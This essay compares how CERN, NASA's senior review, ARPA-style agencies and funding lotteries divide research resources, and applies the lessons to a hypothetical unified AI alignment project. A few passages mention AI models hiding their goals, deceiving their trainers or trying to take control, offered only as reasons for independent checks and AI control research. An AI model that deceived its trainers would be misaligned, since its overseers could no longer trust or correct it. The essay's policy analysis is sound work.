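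CERN's managers had to explain their choice to the laboratory's governing body, the Council, on which its member states sit. About two weeks after the decision, the director for research described both proposals to the Council and gave the reasons for choosing SHiP. The summary of the CERN Council's *Two-Hundred-and-Sixteenth Session of the Council* (2024) calls the choice "the Management's decision". In June the Council ratified a plan that reserved money for the upgrade, about 62 million francs over seven years according to Fraser's *Beam Transfer for the High Intensity facility at ECN3* (2024). A unified project would need a comparable body with the power to question its leaders, which in Hastings-Woodhouse's design would be the board.

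The choice will be hard to reverse. According to *SHiP experiment at the SPS Beam Dump Facility* (2025), workers will dismantle the equipment now in ECN3 before installing SHiP, which should take its first data between 2031 and 2033 and then run for 15 years. If a rival theory of where to look becomes popular in 2035, SHiP will still occupy the hall.

### The LHC detectors

CERN's committees have also made harder choices themselves. At a meeting in Evian in March 1992, four groups presented plans for large general-purpose detectors at the future LHC. Two of the groups, EAGLE and ASCOT, merged later that year to form ATLAS. In 1993 the LHC Experiments Committee supported ATLAS and a second detector, CMS, and turned down a third, L3P.

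The committee handled the specialised detectors differently. Three groups, COBEX, GAJET and LHB, had competing designs for studying particles that contain a bottom quark. In 1994 the committee accepted none of the designs and asked the groups to produce a new one together. The result was LHCb, which still operates.

So an advisory panel can do more than declare several proposals excellent. This panel rejected a serious proposal and told three rival teams to work together. It also kept two general-purpose detectors, built by separate teams with different technology, so that each team could check the other's discoveries. In 2012 both teams found the Higgs boson, and physicists accepted the result far more readily than they would have from one detector.

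A unified project could learn from the different treatment of the two groups. It makes sense to merge teams that want to answer the same question if a joint design would be better than any of the originals, but to keep them apart if the project will need independent confirmation of an answer. In alignment, such confirmation will matter most for claims like "this model is not hiding its goals", where a wrong answer could be disastrous.

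### NASA's senior review

NASA's senior review compares missions that are already running, whereas CERN's committees mostly compare experiments that don't exist yet. NASA's task is therefore closer to what a unified project would face when dividing resources among established alignment teams. The review covers missions that have finished their planned life and whose teams want money to continue. US law requires NASA to review such missions every three years, and NASA's *2025 Senior Review of Operating Missions* describes the review as the agency's highest form of peer review, because it covers a whole portfolio.

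NASA calls for proposals and gives each mission a budget guideline. Mission teams submit a plan that fits the guideline. They also name a lower budget, below which NASA should consider ending the mission, and may list extras they would like if more money becomes available. A panel of scientists rates the missions and writes a report. NASA's managers respond to the report and set the budgets.

The 2025 astrophysics panel had 13 members and reviewed eight missions, including the Hubble Space Telescope, the Chandra X-ray telescope and TESS, which searches for planets around other stars. NASA's *2025 Astrophysics Senior Review Panel Report* sets out three criteria: scientific merit, relevance to the goals of NASA's astrophysics division, and technical capability and management. Scientific merit counted about twice as much as either of the others.

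The panel gave science about half the weight in each mission's overall rating, and relevance and management about a quarter each. But all eight missions received the highest possible rating for the science they could produce in the next three years, so any difference between their overall ratings had to come from relevance or management.

The panel also declined to compare the missions' cost efficiency. It thought no senior review could compare them directly, because the missions differ so much in size, purpose and number of users. Counting papers or citations would not have solved this. Alignment agendas would be hard to compare for the same reason, since a mathematician's proof and a test run on a new model have no common unit of output.

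The panel argued that the missions were worth more together than separately. When two neutron stars merged in August 2017, the Fermi satellite caught the burst of gamma rays, Swift detected ultraviolet light within 15 hours, and Chandra found X-rays after nine days. The source then moved too close to the Sun for most X-ray telescopes, but NuSTAR could still observe it, and XMM-Newton took over later. A panel that rated each telescope alone might have considered NuSTAR expendable, but without it astronomers would have missed several months of X-ray observations.

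Alignment projects could also depend on one another. Suppose one team finds ways to detect deception by studying a model's inner workings, and another deliberately trains models to deceive. The first team needs the second team's models to test its methods. A panel that scored the teams separately might cut the second team's funding and leave the first with no models to test its methods on. NASA's panel noticed such connections without a manager's help, so supporters of advisory panels go too far if they claim that scientists cannot judge balance.

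The managers' budget guideline also influenced the review. For Chandra, the guideline came from the president's budget request for 2025, which would have closed the telescope. NASA told the panel to review a "Minimal-Cost Mission" instead, even though that was expected to cost more than the guideline allowed. Otherwise, the panel would have been judging a shutdown plan. Leaders of a unified project could also use guidelines to influence a review. If they gave agent foundations enough money for only one researcher, reviewers could truthfully report that the plan would achieve little.

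NASA had asked the mission teams for the budget below which it should consider ending each mission. The panel thought most teams instead gave a higher figure, the smallest budget that would still produce a lot of good science. Alignment teams would be tempted to do the same, since no team wants to tell its managers how little it could survive on.

### What managers did with the ratings

The panel finished its report in March 2025. NASA (2025) replied that June, quoting the panel's praise for the missions and saying that it expected to continue at least five of the eight under the president's budget request for 2026. Up to three might therefore have to end, and because all eight had the highest possible rating for scientific potential, the ratings gave no basis for choosing among them.

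Congress rejected most of the proposed cut to NASA's science budget in January 2026, which eased the pressure on the missions. The panel's judgement of them had not changed. The dispute between the White House and Congress largely determined how many of the eight could continue.

NASA got a clearer answer from an earlier review, in 2008, when the astrophysics panel ranked ten missions and put Gravity Probe B last. The satellite had tested two predictions of Einstein's general theory of relativity, and its team at Stanford wanted money to finish analysing data that unexpected electrical effects had made hard to interpret. NASA ended its support that year. The team continued with money from other sources, including a Saudi research agency, and in 2011 published results that agreed with both predictions. One of the measurements was much less precise than planned, so astronomers can still argue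 about whether the panel was wrong.

In 2008 the panel's ranking gave NASA a reason to stop one particular mission, but a similar panel reporting to NASA in 2025 gave it no such reason. An advisory panel's influence therefore depends partly on how widely its ratings are spread. If the ratings are far apart, a manager who ignores them has to explain why, but if they are similar, the manager can choose almost anything and claim the panel's support.

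### When the ratings tie

Ties are likely whenever weak proposals drop out before the panel meets. Bernhard and Gatignon note that several groups suggested ideas for ECN3, but only three became full proposals. NASA's missions had all passed a long selection process before launch, and most had also passed earlier senior reviews. A unified project's agendas would also have been screened, since the project would be unlikely to give processors and a team to an idea that nobody competent believed in.

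Reviewers may also be reluctant to rate some candidates below others. Astronomers on NASA's panel knew that a low rating might help to end a telescope their colleagues used, at a time when the whole field faced cuts. The panel gave every mission the top rating. Nobody can tell from the ratings alone whether it did so to avoid that risk or because it honestly judged that these very productive telescopes deserved it.

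One reply is that certifying every option as sound is useful in itself. CERN's managers could choose between SHiP and HIKE on strategic grounds because they knew that either would be a good experiment. Without the committees' review, they might have chosen a detector that could not work. Congress could also see from NASA's ratings that closing any of the missions would lose good science, which is a reason to enlarge the budget as well as advice about dividing it. If a panel in a unified project found ten agendas excellent and the project had enough processors for only six, its leaders should ask whether alignment as a whole was getting too few.

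This reply works better for CERN than it would for alignment. Physicists could simulate how sensitive SHiP and HIKE would be, and they largely agreed on what would count as a discovery. Alignment researchers disagree about what the problem is. A panel might certify that a study on reducing false statements is careful and feasible, even though half its members believe the study has no bearing on whether an advanced system would try to take control. Managers would then learn little from the certification about whether the work would make the project safer.

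Certification also has value only if the panel sometimes refuses it. If the panel passes everything, managers can choose for any reason, and they could call most reasons "strategic". In a unified project, the leaders' strategy would include finishing the next model. They could keep choosing the approved agendas that also make models more useful to customers or soldiers. Each choice would look defensible, and the agendas that mattered most for safety could lose resources year after year without ever getting a bad review from the panel.

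A project could reduce this danger by making its leaders state their weights before the panel meets. If they want half the effort to go to protection against takeover within three years, they should say so, and the panel can rate each agenda against that aim. Leaders who later depart from the result would have to explain in writing what had changed. CERN's study group identified the weights as the main issue in the ECN3 decision months before the Research Board met, but its report did not set them.

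A panel may also find it easier to rank additions than whole programmes. NASA's panel would not rank eight missions by scientific potential, but it sorted their requests for extra money into three tiers. Requests that would protect a spacecraft came first. NuSTAR, for example, has no satellite navigation receiver and needed a commercial tracking service in case the military could not track it. The second tier covered repairs and improvements that would produce more science. Within that tier, the panel ranked one of Chandra's cameras first, more money for users of the IXPE telescope second, and a new data product from TESS third. The panel also put every mission's basic plan ahead of every extra.

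This resembles the system of basic plans and separately rated additions that could replace a payline in a unified project, and it suggests that reviewers can use such a system. Reviewers would consider what each team could achieve with the next hundred processors, which is the question the manager has to answer. However, managers would still have to decide on their own whether to keep each basic plan.

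Ties would often do less harm in alignment than in physics, because many of the resources can be divided. CERN could not give SHiP half of ECN3, but a unified project that found two agendas equally promising could usually give each half of the processors. It would have to choose between them, as CERN did, only when they needed something teams cannot share, such as a very large training run with a single design, or the full attention of the few people who know how to carry one out.

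### What each verdict would mean for an alignment team

NASA's panel found that for most missions, a verdict to continue at the guideline budget now meant a cut, because guidelines had not kept up with inflation. Teams that were already efficient had to give up staff, capabilities or support for outside users. An alignment team's costs could rise in a similar way. If each new model needs several times as much computing power to study, a team with a constant number of processors will fall further behind with every model. An alignment panel should therefore say what "continue" is meant to preserve, for example the ability to test the newest model within a month of its completion.

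Expansion would work like NASA's extras. A team would say what it could do with three more researchers or twice the processors, and the panel would rank that request against other teams' requests. The manager would then check whether qualified researchers exist, because a project can buy processors faster than it can train a researcher in a small specialty.

NASA's teams had to describe a reduced mission as an option between continuing and stopping. The panel preferred a temporary emergency cut, even below the level the teams had named, to ending a mission, but warned that such a cut would badly damage the science and could not be sustained. The equivalent for an alignment agenda would be a small group that keeps its access to models and follows new results but starts nothing large. Funding this group would be worthwhile if the agenda might become important later, for instance if a future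 model showed the kind of deception the team had studied, but not if the project simply wanted to avoid telling people that their work had ended.

A panel that recommends a merger should state which question the joint team must answer, as the LHC committee did when it asked three groups for one new design. Otherwise the larger team will probably absorb the smaller and carry on as before. Before they join, the two teams should also write down where they disagree, because after a year of working together they may forget why one of them doubted the other's approach.

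A verdict to stop is the hardest to reverse. NASA's panel called termination an irreversible "solution" to what is sometimes a short-term problem, and it warned that even temporary cuts, if severe, would do damage including "irreplaceable drains of expertise." Telescopes at least leave behind a public archive. The panel wanted missions to document their data and software well enough for people to use them decades later, and to plan a "last call" for the observations that astronomers would most regret missing.

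An alignment team could do something similar. Before closing, it could spend two or three months running the experiments that would best show whether its approach was worth pursuing, and then store its code, trained models and records of failures. Much of what the team knew would still be lost. Researchers rarely write down which results they have learned to distrust or which promising ideas they have already tried, partly because journal editors have little interest in such information. A project that stopped an agenda could move one or two of the agenda's researchers to another team and give them a few weeks a year to study the old questions in new models. If they found something, the project would have someone who knew how to restart the work.

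## The case for letting programme directors choose

When CERN's committees and NASA's panel gave rival proposals equal ratings, managers had to choose. Some people would have individuals choose from the start. They would find a few with unusually good judgement about research, give each a budget, and let them decide what to fund. The US Department of Defense's DARPA, founded in 1958 as ARPA, works this way. Its imitators include American agencies for energy and intelligence research, SPRIN-D in Germany, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

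### Why one person might choose better than a panel

Suppose ten reviewers score two alignment agendas out of 10. Three give the first agenda a 10 and seven give it a 3, while all ten give the second a 6. The averages are 5.1 and 6, so a panel that follows its average will fund the second, which no reviewer is excited about. Any of the three enthusiasts, if choosing alone, would have funded the first. Whether that would be better depends on whether the enthusiasts know something the others don't. They may have studied the idea longest, but people also tend to study ideas they already like.

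A director can also act faster than a panel that meets a few times a year. The geneticist Eric Lander wanted a proposed American health agency to be able to start and stop funding for projects "at a moment's notice", according to The Cancer Letter's *ARPA-H would launch 1,000 drugs, Eric Lander promises NIH advisors* (2021). A director who can withdraw after six months risks much less by backing an unpopular idea than a panel that commits money for years.

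Supporters also want the person who designs the research to control the money. The Institute for Progress' *Fund Organizations, Not Projects* (2022) cites Arati Prabhakar, a former director of DARPA, who thinks this is a big part of why the model works. But in a unified project the team leaders design most experiments, so the argument might equally justify giving each team its own budget with no director above them. ARPA's defenders would answer that a director designs the programme as a whole, which no single team can do.

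### How an ARPA-type agency works

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) identifies two key elements of the ARPA model: flexible administration, and programme directors with real authority to design programmes, select projects and manage them actively. ARIA's published procedures show what this involves.

ARIA starts by looking for people. In *Become an ARIA Programme Director*, Fisher (2026), the agency's chief executive, writes that applicants need imagination and judgement about which bets could be transformational, but do not need a fully formed plan. Her call set a deadline of 28 September, followed by online interviews, a day for finalists in December and a start in May 2027. According to ARIA's *How we work*, directors define "opportunity spaces", which are important but under-researched areas, and then build programmes within them.

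The UK government's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021), a policy statement published before the agency existed, gives an invented example in which an engineer applies with an idea for a flying personal transport device. Within weeks, ARIA pays her £50,000 to spend three months on a fuller proposal. If the proposal succeeds, ARIA hires her and gives her £20 million over five years. She can start and stop projects as evidence comes in, and each decision needs only two approvals, from the head of her technical office and the chief executive.

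ARIA's rules for choosing projects within a programme are more elaborate than this suggests. Under the version ARIA (2024) issued, applicants first send a concept paper of at most three pages, and the agency encourages or discourages a full proposal. The director and at least three other experts, two of them from outside ARIA, review each full proposal. They score it on each criterion and overall, but the overall score is not an average, because ARIA expects proposals to be very strong in some areas and weaker in others. No expert can pass or fail an applicant. After meeting the reviewers, the director recommends a whole set of projects and defends it at a formal selection meeting. The chief executive gives final approval.

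ARIA's directors do consult an independent panel. But CERN's committees compared whole experiments, whereas ARIA's reviewers judge projects for a programme whose aims the director has already set. They can warn that a project is badly designed, but nobody asks them whether a different programme would be a better use of the money.

Smaller awards outside the programmes, worth £10,000 to £500,000, need review by only the director and one other person, usually a member of staff (ARIA, 2025). A unified project could use similar awards to try out ideas that fit no existing agenda.

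Researchers report every quarter on milestones they agreed at the start of the project. ARIA expects the reporting to take two to four hours, plus an hour's meeting with the programme team. The team rates each project green, amber or red, and ARIA expects many to be amber much of the time because ambitious research is uncertain. After a review, the director may change a project's funding or redefine what it should produce. If the researchers miss their milestones and cannot find another way to contribute to the programme, ARIA would end the agreement. It would keep paying any doctoral students whose full training it had agreed to fund, which makes stopping a project less harmful and perhaps easier.

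ARIA has also used this approach for research close to alignment. Its Safeguarded AI programme looks for ways to give mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. For one part of the programme, ARIA planned a second phase in which the director and at least two technical reviewers would meet the shortlisted teams, and the director would then recommend a single recipient. This differs from having a panel rank the teams and choose the top one, because the director's theory of AI safety would shape both the research question and the choice of team.

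Ministers have no say in these choices under the UK government's *ARIA independence agreement*, and ARIA keeps its own board members and advisers out of funding decisions. This independence would be harder to copy in a unified project. ARIA's chief executive approves every set of projects, and someone in the same role at a unified project would also be responsible for finishing the next model.

### The "CERN for AI" blueprint

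Despite its name, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) takes its method for choosing research from ARPA. The blueprint, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, is for a large institution that would study how to make general-purpose AI trustworthy, train large models, build applications and develop hardware. The think tank has estimated that the institution would need €30–35 billion in its first three years.

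A programme would begin with an open call or a chosen area of research. A director on probation would then spend three months refining the plan and defending it before the institution's leaders and independent experts. The director would have to present a strategy, the resources needed, measures of success and checkpoints. Programmes that passed would run for five to seven years, with outside reviews at agreed milestones.

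Petropoulos and colleagues call the three-month period standard for ARPA-type programmes, but they cite the British policy statement, where the figure appears in the example of the invented engineer. ARIA's directors may need longer. The second group joined in April 2025, and guidance ARIA wrote after the government's June spending review still described them as developing their programmes.

Approved programmes would follow one of two tracks. On the open track, a director would fund a network of universities and companies. On the other, a full-time team would work in-house, often on secure premises, on research that is sensitive or needs long collaboration. Staff called systems engineers would look for connections between programmes. According to the blueprint, DARPA spent 7–9% of its research budget on this work in 2017. The engineers might notice that one team depends on another, which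 a director focused on a single agenda could miss.

The blueprint divides authority among five bodies.

| Body | Members | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Member Representative Board | One political representative from each member country, possibly with one from the European Commission | Appoints the Executive Director and approves major decisions about scaling and releasing models |
| Mission Alignment Board | Independent experts who propose their own successors | Audits strategic matters and advises on the first choice of programmes |
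| Scaling and Deployment Board | Independent experts | Advises on enlarging programmes and spreading models, and audits safety and security |
| Leadership | An Executive Director and four other directors | Makes internal decisions, with the Executive Director able to overrule the others |
| Programme panels | Independent experts chosen for each programme by the Director of Research | Help refine a programme, recommend whether to approve it, and evaluate it later |

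Petropoulos and colleagues want politicians on the top board because they expect governments to seek influence anyway and prefer them to do it openly. The politicians would set strategy but stay out of daily decisions, since countries might otherwise favour programmes that help their own industries.

The same experts on a programme panel would spend three months improving a plan and then say whether it should go ahead, a weakness that the Alignment Project avoided. They would also join only after the Director of Research had picked the programme's director. Neither advisory board has the explicit task of comparing established programmes and recommending which should shrink. The blueprint reserves a quarter of resources for foundational research, but the leaders would divide the rest.

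That proposal was for one institution among many, so the institution could concentrate on problems that universities and companies were unlikely to tackle. A unified project could not rely on others to cover what it left out. For security, most alignment work on its newest models would also have to happen in-house, which would weaken one of the ARPA model's main advantages. ARPA-type agencies avoid hiring researchers full-time so that they can move money easily, whereas a director who stops an in-house project has to find new work for its researchers.

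### How much ARPA's successes prove

Supporters usually begin with ARPANET, which led to the internet, and then mention GPS and the first weather satellite. A fair assessment would also cover DARPA's forgotten programmes and what other funders could have done with the same money. Some of DARPA's success may reflect its larger budget, which the Centre for Future Generations puts at $4.1 billion, compared with €256 million in 2024 for Pathfinder, the EU's main fund for early-stage technology.

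The Institute for Progress says there is "little question" that privately managed research is more efficient than government-managed research. Even if this is true, it does not show that directors choose better than panels. Private organisations differ from public ones in pay, hiring rules and much else, and DARPA is part of the government.

Supporters also expect most programmes to fail. The UK government said this about ARIA's programmes, and Petropoulos and colleagues would be satisfied if about 10% of programmes met their goals. That is a sensible attitude to risky research, but it makes the method difficult to test, because supporters can dismiss each failure as expected and treat each success as proof. Petropoulos and colleagues blame added bureaucracy for the decline in DARPA's results in later years. They admit that it is too early to judge ARIA or SPRIN-D by their results.

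The same problem makes it hard to hold directors to account. A director is easier to blame than a committee, which is part of the model's appeal. But the British government expected directors to serve three to five years, and ARIA expects its full effects to take a decade or more, so many directors will have left before anyone knows whether they chose well. In *ARIA has appointed its programme directors*, Coe welcomes an approach that "explicitly rejects short-term accountability". A unified project's board may be less willing to accept this, since a bad choice could contribute to an unsafe model within the director's term.

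A 10% success rate would also be harder to accept in alignment. If a project ran ten programmes, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of success, the probability that all would fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A technology agency can survive that outcome, but a project about to train a dangerous system would need another plan, such as delaying the training. The project would also have to recognise a success, and it is harder to tell whether a model is honest than whether a GPS receiver works.

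### When a director is wrong

Suppose a director believes that researchers can make advanced AI safe by reading its internal workings, and funds twelve projects on that basis. The director will probably notice a careless team at a quarterly review and move the money. But if the belief is wrong, all twelve projects may meet their milestones and still contribute nothing. ARIA's selection meeting would not reveal this, because its purpose is to check whether the choices are fair and fit the programme's objective, not whether the objective is right.

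Defenders would point to the incubation period, when outside experts can attack the central idea before most of the money is spent. Later reviews give them more chances, and the programme's fixed budget and end date limit the damage. These safeguards reduce waste, but they do less to prevent directors from ending promising projects, for example because a project no longer fits the programme.

Defenders also say that no single director has to be right if there are several. This argument depends on who selects them. In the earlier example, three out of ten reviewers believed in the unpopular agenda. If a project picked five directors at random from a large field with the same share of believers, the chance of at least one believer would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. But projects do not pick directors at random, and a chief executive who thinks the agenda is foolish may see belief in it as a sign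 of poor judgement and reject every believer.

Choosing a director would often mean choosing an agenda, so the project's leaders would still face the hardest part of dividing resources. They would have to decide whether to give a budget to the interpretability enthusiast or the theorist of agent foundations, and how large each budget should be. To get variety, they could let several people with different views each appoint a director without the others' consent, but the leaders would then have to accept some appointments they thought were mistakes.

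### Whether five years is too long

The director of a five-year programme that began in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, would have planned around much weaker models and by the end might have spent years on a problem that no longer mattered. Directors are free to change projects, and an ARPA programme is supposed to have an evolving vision. A director who works closely with researchers could also respond to a new model sooner than a panel could. But directors will find it much easier to replace a project than to admit that the programme's central idea is obsolete, especially if they were hired because of that idea.

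Some alignment research needs five years. A small group working on the mathematics of agents may produce little in the first two years, and a director with a secure budget could protect it from impatient colleagues. In research on controlling the newest models, each model can change both the dangers and the methods available, so there is little reason to give the two kinds of programme the same length.

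Hiring also takes time. ARIA's 2026 applicants faced about seven months between the application deadline and the start date, and a three-month incubation would bring the total to ten months before they funded any large project. A unified project could save most of this time by promoting its own researchers. They would know the models and the staff, but most would come from teams competing for the money. ARIA avoids this conflict of interest by barring its staff and their families from applying for its funding.

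The project could appoint a director for five years, with enough money for a stable team, but promise processors for only one year at a time. The director could then pursue an unpopular idea without tying up a large part of a data centre until the end of the programme. Someone would still have to divide the processors among the directors every year, and the directors could hardly be trusted to do it themselves.

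## The case for keeping part of the budget out of any ranking

Scoring panels, advisory committees and programme directors all look for the best agendas. Supporters of a fourth position argue that the agendas that look best individually may not make the best set. They want a project to reserve some of its researchers and processors for work that its panel and leaders would rank too low to fund.

### Ten teams and two agendas

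A hypothetical project has ten teams and two agendas. Agenda A has a 50% chance of being workable, and agenda B has a 30% chance. If an agenda is workable, each team assigned to it has an independent 30% chance of making it succeed. The chance that *n* teams all fail at a workable agenda is 0.7ⁿ, so A succeeds with probability 0.5(1 − 0.7ⁿ) and B with probability 0.3(1 − 0.7ⁿ).

Reviewers who rated each team's plan separately would prefer A every time, because a lone team has a 15% chance of success on A and a 9% chance on B. If the project follows their ratings and puts all ten teams on A, its chance of success is 49%. If it puts six teams on A and four on B, A's chance falls to 44%, but B has a 23% chance. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.56 × 0.77), or 57%.

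The split does better because each extra team on the same agenda adds less than the one before. The tenth team on A raises the project's chance of success by only 0.6 of a percentage point. Moving that team to B would be worthwhile even if B had only a 4% chance of being workable.

Now suppose that B is workable only if A is. The four teams on B then help only when A's teams would probably have succeeded anyway. The split gives 47%, slightly worse than putting everyone on A. But if the agendas rest on opposite assumptions and so can't both be workable, the same split gives 67%.

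| Teams on A and B | Never both workable | Independent | B workable only if A is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| 8 and 2 | 62% | 55% | 48% |
| 6 and 4 | 67% | 57% | 47% |
| 5 and 5 | 67% | 56% | 46% |

A panel therefore has to judge both how good each agenda is and how the agendas' failures are related. The second judgment can be rough. In this example, the six-four split is better than putting all ten teams on A unless A is also workable in more than about 90% of the cases where B is.

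A panel could start by asking every team which assumption, if false, would make its work useless. Iterative alignment, for example, relies on models not deceiving their trainers. If it were the main agenda, a second one that relied on the same assumption would add little, even if reviewers rated it highly. AI control does not rely on that assumption, so it could add more even with a lower rating.

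### How scientists divide themselves

The example closely follows a model from philosophy of science. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher 1990) imagines a ruler who knows exactly how promising each theory or method is and decides what every scientist works on. If *N* people can use two methods, whose chances of being workable are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the ruler should assign (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/(2*k*) of them to the better method, where *k* measures how quickly returns diminish. In the example *k* is about 0.36, so the ruler should put 5.7 of the ten teams on A. Kitcher simplified the algebra by assuming that the two methods never both succeed, which is the most favourable case for a split, but he reports similar conclusions without that assumption.

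One of Kitcher's historical cases is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no available force could move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for their persistence, even if the evidence of the time favoured their opponents.

Nobody assigned du Toit to this work, and ambition alone can sometimes lead researchers to spread out across methods. Suppose whoever solves a problem wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Once most researchers have chosen the better method, an ambitious one may have a better chance of the prize with the other. Under Kitcher's rule for when researchers switch methods, the ten teams in the example would settle with seven on A and three on B. The project's chance of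 success would then be within half a percentage point of its chance under the best split.

A unified project that assigns its own teams would lose this mechanism, because a researcher who thought A was overcrowded could not take B to another funder. One way to replace it is a protected share, which is a part of the budget reserved for a stated class of work, however that work is ranked.

However, none of this proves that a project should take money out of anyone's control. Kitcher's ruler divides the scientists by judging the whole set. A good panel could do the same by asking what one more team would add to each agenda, and rating additions to each team's basic plan would roughly do this. The case for a protected share also depends on the claim that real panels and managers will put too many teams on their favourite agenda. They might do so because they distrust unfamiliar ideas, rate plans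 one at a time, or want results before the next model is ready. If they don't, a fixed share can only stop them from choosing the best division.

### Trying agendas together or in turn

A project could also try its agendas in turn, with everyone working on one and moving to the next if it fails. Economists who studied American weapons programmes compared this with working on several approaches at once. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, written for the research organisation RAND, Nelson (1959) finds the case for parallel work clearest when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

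*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) examines an example from a later paper by Nelson (1961). An air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and has a 40% chance of revealing a good design and a 60% chance of revealing a poor one. A good design would need another $50 million and 20 months of development, and a poor one would need another $100 million and 50 months. The air force develops a good design if it finds one and a poor design otherwise.

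| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Total if each month costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months | $148 million |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months | $139 million |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months | $137 million |
| Up to three in turn | $80 million | 66 months | $146 million |

Building two prototypes at once is cheaper and faster than building one, because the second often saves the air force from developing a poor design. Scherer objects that Nelson did not consider building prototypes one after another, which is the cheapest strategy in this example but also the slowest. The best choice depends on the cost of delay. If delay costs $1 million a month, it is best to build three prototypes at once.

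A unified project that expected to train a dangerous system within two years would have a very strong reason to avoid delay unless it was willing to pause. That favours parallel work on alignment. The case for parallel work also depends on cheap prototypes, and that condition is harder to meet. A few theorists or some experiments on small models cost little compared with a frontier training run, but researchers may be able to test some agendas only on frontier-scale models.

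The American atomic bomb project shows why a ranking made at any one time can be a poor guide. According to Scherer, officials at first supported five ways of producing the bomb's fissile material, at an expected cost of about $100 million each, and took four of them into production. They changed their minds several times between 1940 and 1943 about which methods were most promising. The centrifuge method was one of the favourites in December 1941, but by November 1942 officials had cancelled its production plant. A project that had funded only one favourite in 1941 could easily have chosen the centrifuge. The bomb project's managers avoided this without protecting any share of the budget from ranking, but they had a wartime budget.

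### Searching where reviewers cannot see

In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, Avin asks whether a funder should sometimes choose projects at random. He simulates a field of science as a landscape of hills, where each point is a possible project and its height is the value of the result. Scientists spend two to seven years on a project, then try to move to the highest neighbouring point and compete with newcomers for funding. Avin represents peer review as a funder that picks the highest candidates it can see, but it can see only points close to past or present projects. Each finished project uses up the value of its point. In some runs, major discoveries also reduce the value of similar projects and create new hills elsewhere.

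On large landscapes, a lottery produced significantly more valuable research over 50 simulated years than peer review did. Avin also tried giving half the money to the best projects the funder could see and half by lottery to projects it could not see. This mixture kept an advantage over peer review even when the funder could see four or five steps away instead of two. A funder that could see the whole landscape did best of all, so choosing at random helps because the funder's view is limited.

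The simulation only weakly supports a lottery inside a unified project. It adds up the value of many discoveries over decades, but the project might need one agenda to succeed within a few years. The simulated scientists are equally skilled and do not share findings until their grants end. New candidates also appear at random points on the landscape, whereas real researchers cluster around popular ideas, and a lottery would reproduce that clustering. If 90 out of 100 eligible proposals belonged to one agenda and the project drew ten, all ten would have a one-in-three chance of coming from that agenda. Separate draws for agendas that rest on different assumptions would avoid this.

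### Shares, draws and golden tickets

The Centre for Future Generations, in its blueprint for a "CERN for AI", would reserve at least 25% of both computing power and staff spending for foundational programmes. It argues that resources might otherwise drift towards quick wins and immediate applications. The figure seems to come from giving foundational research at least equal weight with three other areas, not from an estimate of what the research needs. Nobody has built the institution, so there is no record of how well the minimum works.

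Including computing power makes sense, because a share of salaries alone could leave researchers with nothing to run their experiments on. But the protected class is wide enough to cover both research on the inner workings of models and work on making them reason more reliably, which companies already have good commercial reasons to fund. Leaders could meet the 25% minimum with the commercially useful work and drop the rest. A unified project could instead define its protected class by the failure it is meant to guard against, for example as research that would still be useful if the newest models were deceiving their trainers.

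In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder chooses among the rest at random. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, suggest a draw among the proposals that reviewers consider most meritorious, because they think panels cannot rank those accurately. Avin (2018), in *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds*, would have reviewers sort short proposals by merit. The funder would support those of known high merit (perhaps a tenth), reject those of known low merit (perhaps 50–60%), and hold a draw for the rest, including proposals whose merit nobody can judge. This wider draw could include unfamiliar agendas, which might never reach a draw limited to the work reviewers admire most.

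Several funders have awarded grants by lottery. Avin (2018), in *Mavericks and Lotteries*, describes two schemes meant to encourage novel ideas: New Zealand's Explorer Grants, which began in 2013, and the Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!" programme, which changed its selection method in 2017. *Introduction*, an essay on peer review and lotteries, reports that the Volkswagen Foundation has finished its trial and that the Swiss National Science Foundation can break ties by lot in all its funding calls. The British Academy has used a lottery for small research grants. These schemes show that respected funders can allocate money by lottery, but not that the winners do better research than a panel's choices would have.

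A *golden ticket* lets one reviewer fund a proposal whatever the rest of the panel thinks. Any of the three enthusiasts in the earlier example of ten reviewers could have used one. Unlike a lottery, a ticket makes use of what an enthusiast knows. A project could also record who used each ticket and check years later whose choices had led to good research. But a ticket can help an agenda only if someone on the panel believes in that agenda, and a project would have to limit the number of tickets, since a panel of 20 with one each could commit most of the budget. There seems to be little published evidence on whether golden tickets lead to better research.

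### Thresholds, expiry dates and minimum sizes

A protected share can keep an agenda going long after it has stopped producing anything useful. This does little harm when only a few people are involved. Joseph Priestley went on defending phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning materials released, after nearly everyone else had given it up. Kitcher thinks it was "no bad thing" that Priestley and a few others gave the theory every last chance. Doing the same for an alignment agenda that occupied a quarter of a data centre would be much more expensive.

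An expiry date limits the cost of protecting an agenda. The project would protect the agenda for a stated period, after which the agenda would have to compete in the ordinary ranking or qualify for protection again. To decide whether it qualifies, the panel could ask whether the team had produced what it promised and whether its work still insured against a failure of the main approach. The panel should not require the agenda to beat its rivals, since that would bring the ranking back. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* describes managers who keep several approaches going until they can make a clear choice. An expiry date also makes the project's managers check whether they can make that choice yet.

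The project also needs an entry threshold for proposals, because a fixed share would otherwise force it to spend the money even when nobody had a sound idea. If too few proposals passed, the project could lend the unused money to ordinary research for a year. Its leaders and largest teams would gain from such loans, so someone else should set the threshold.

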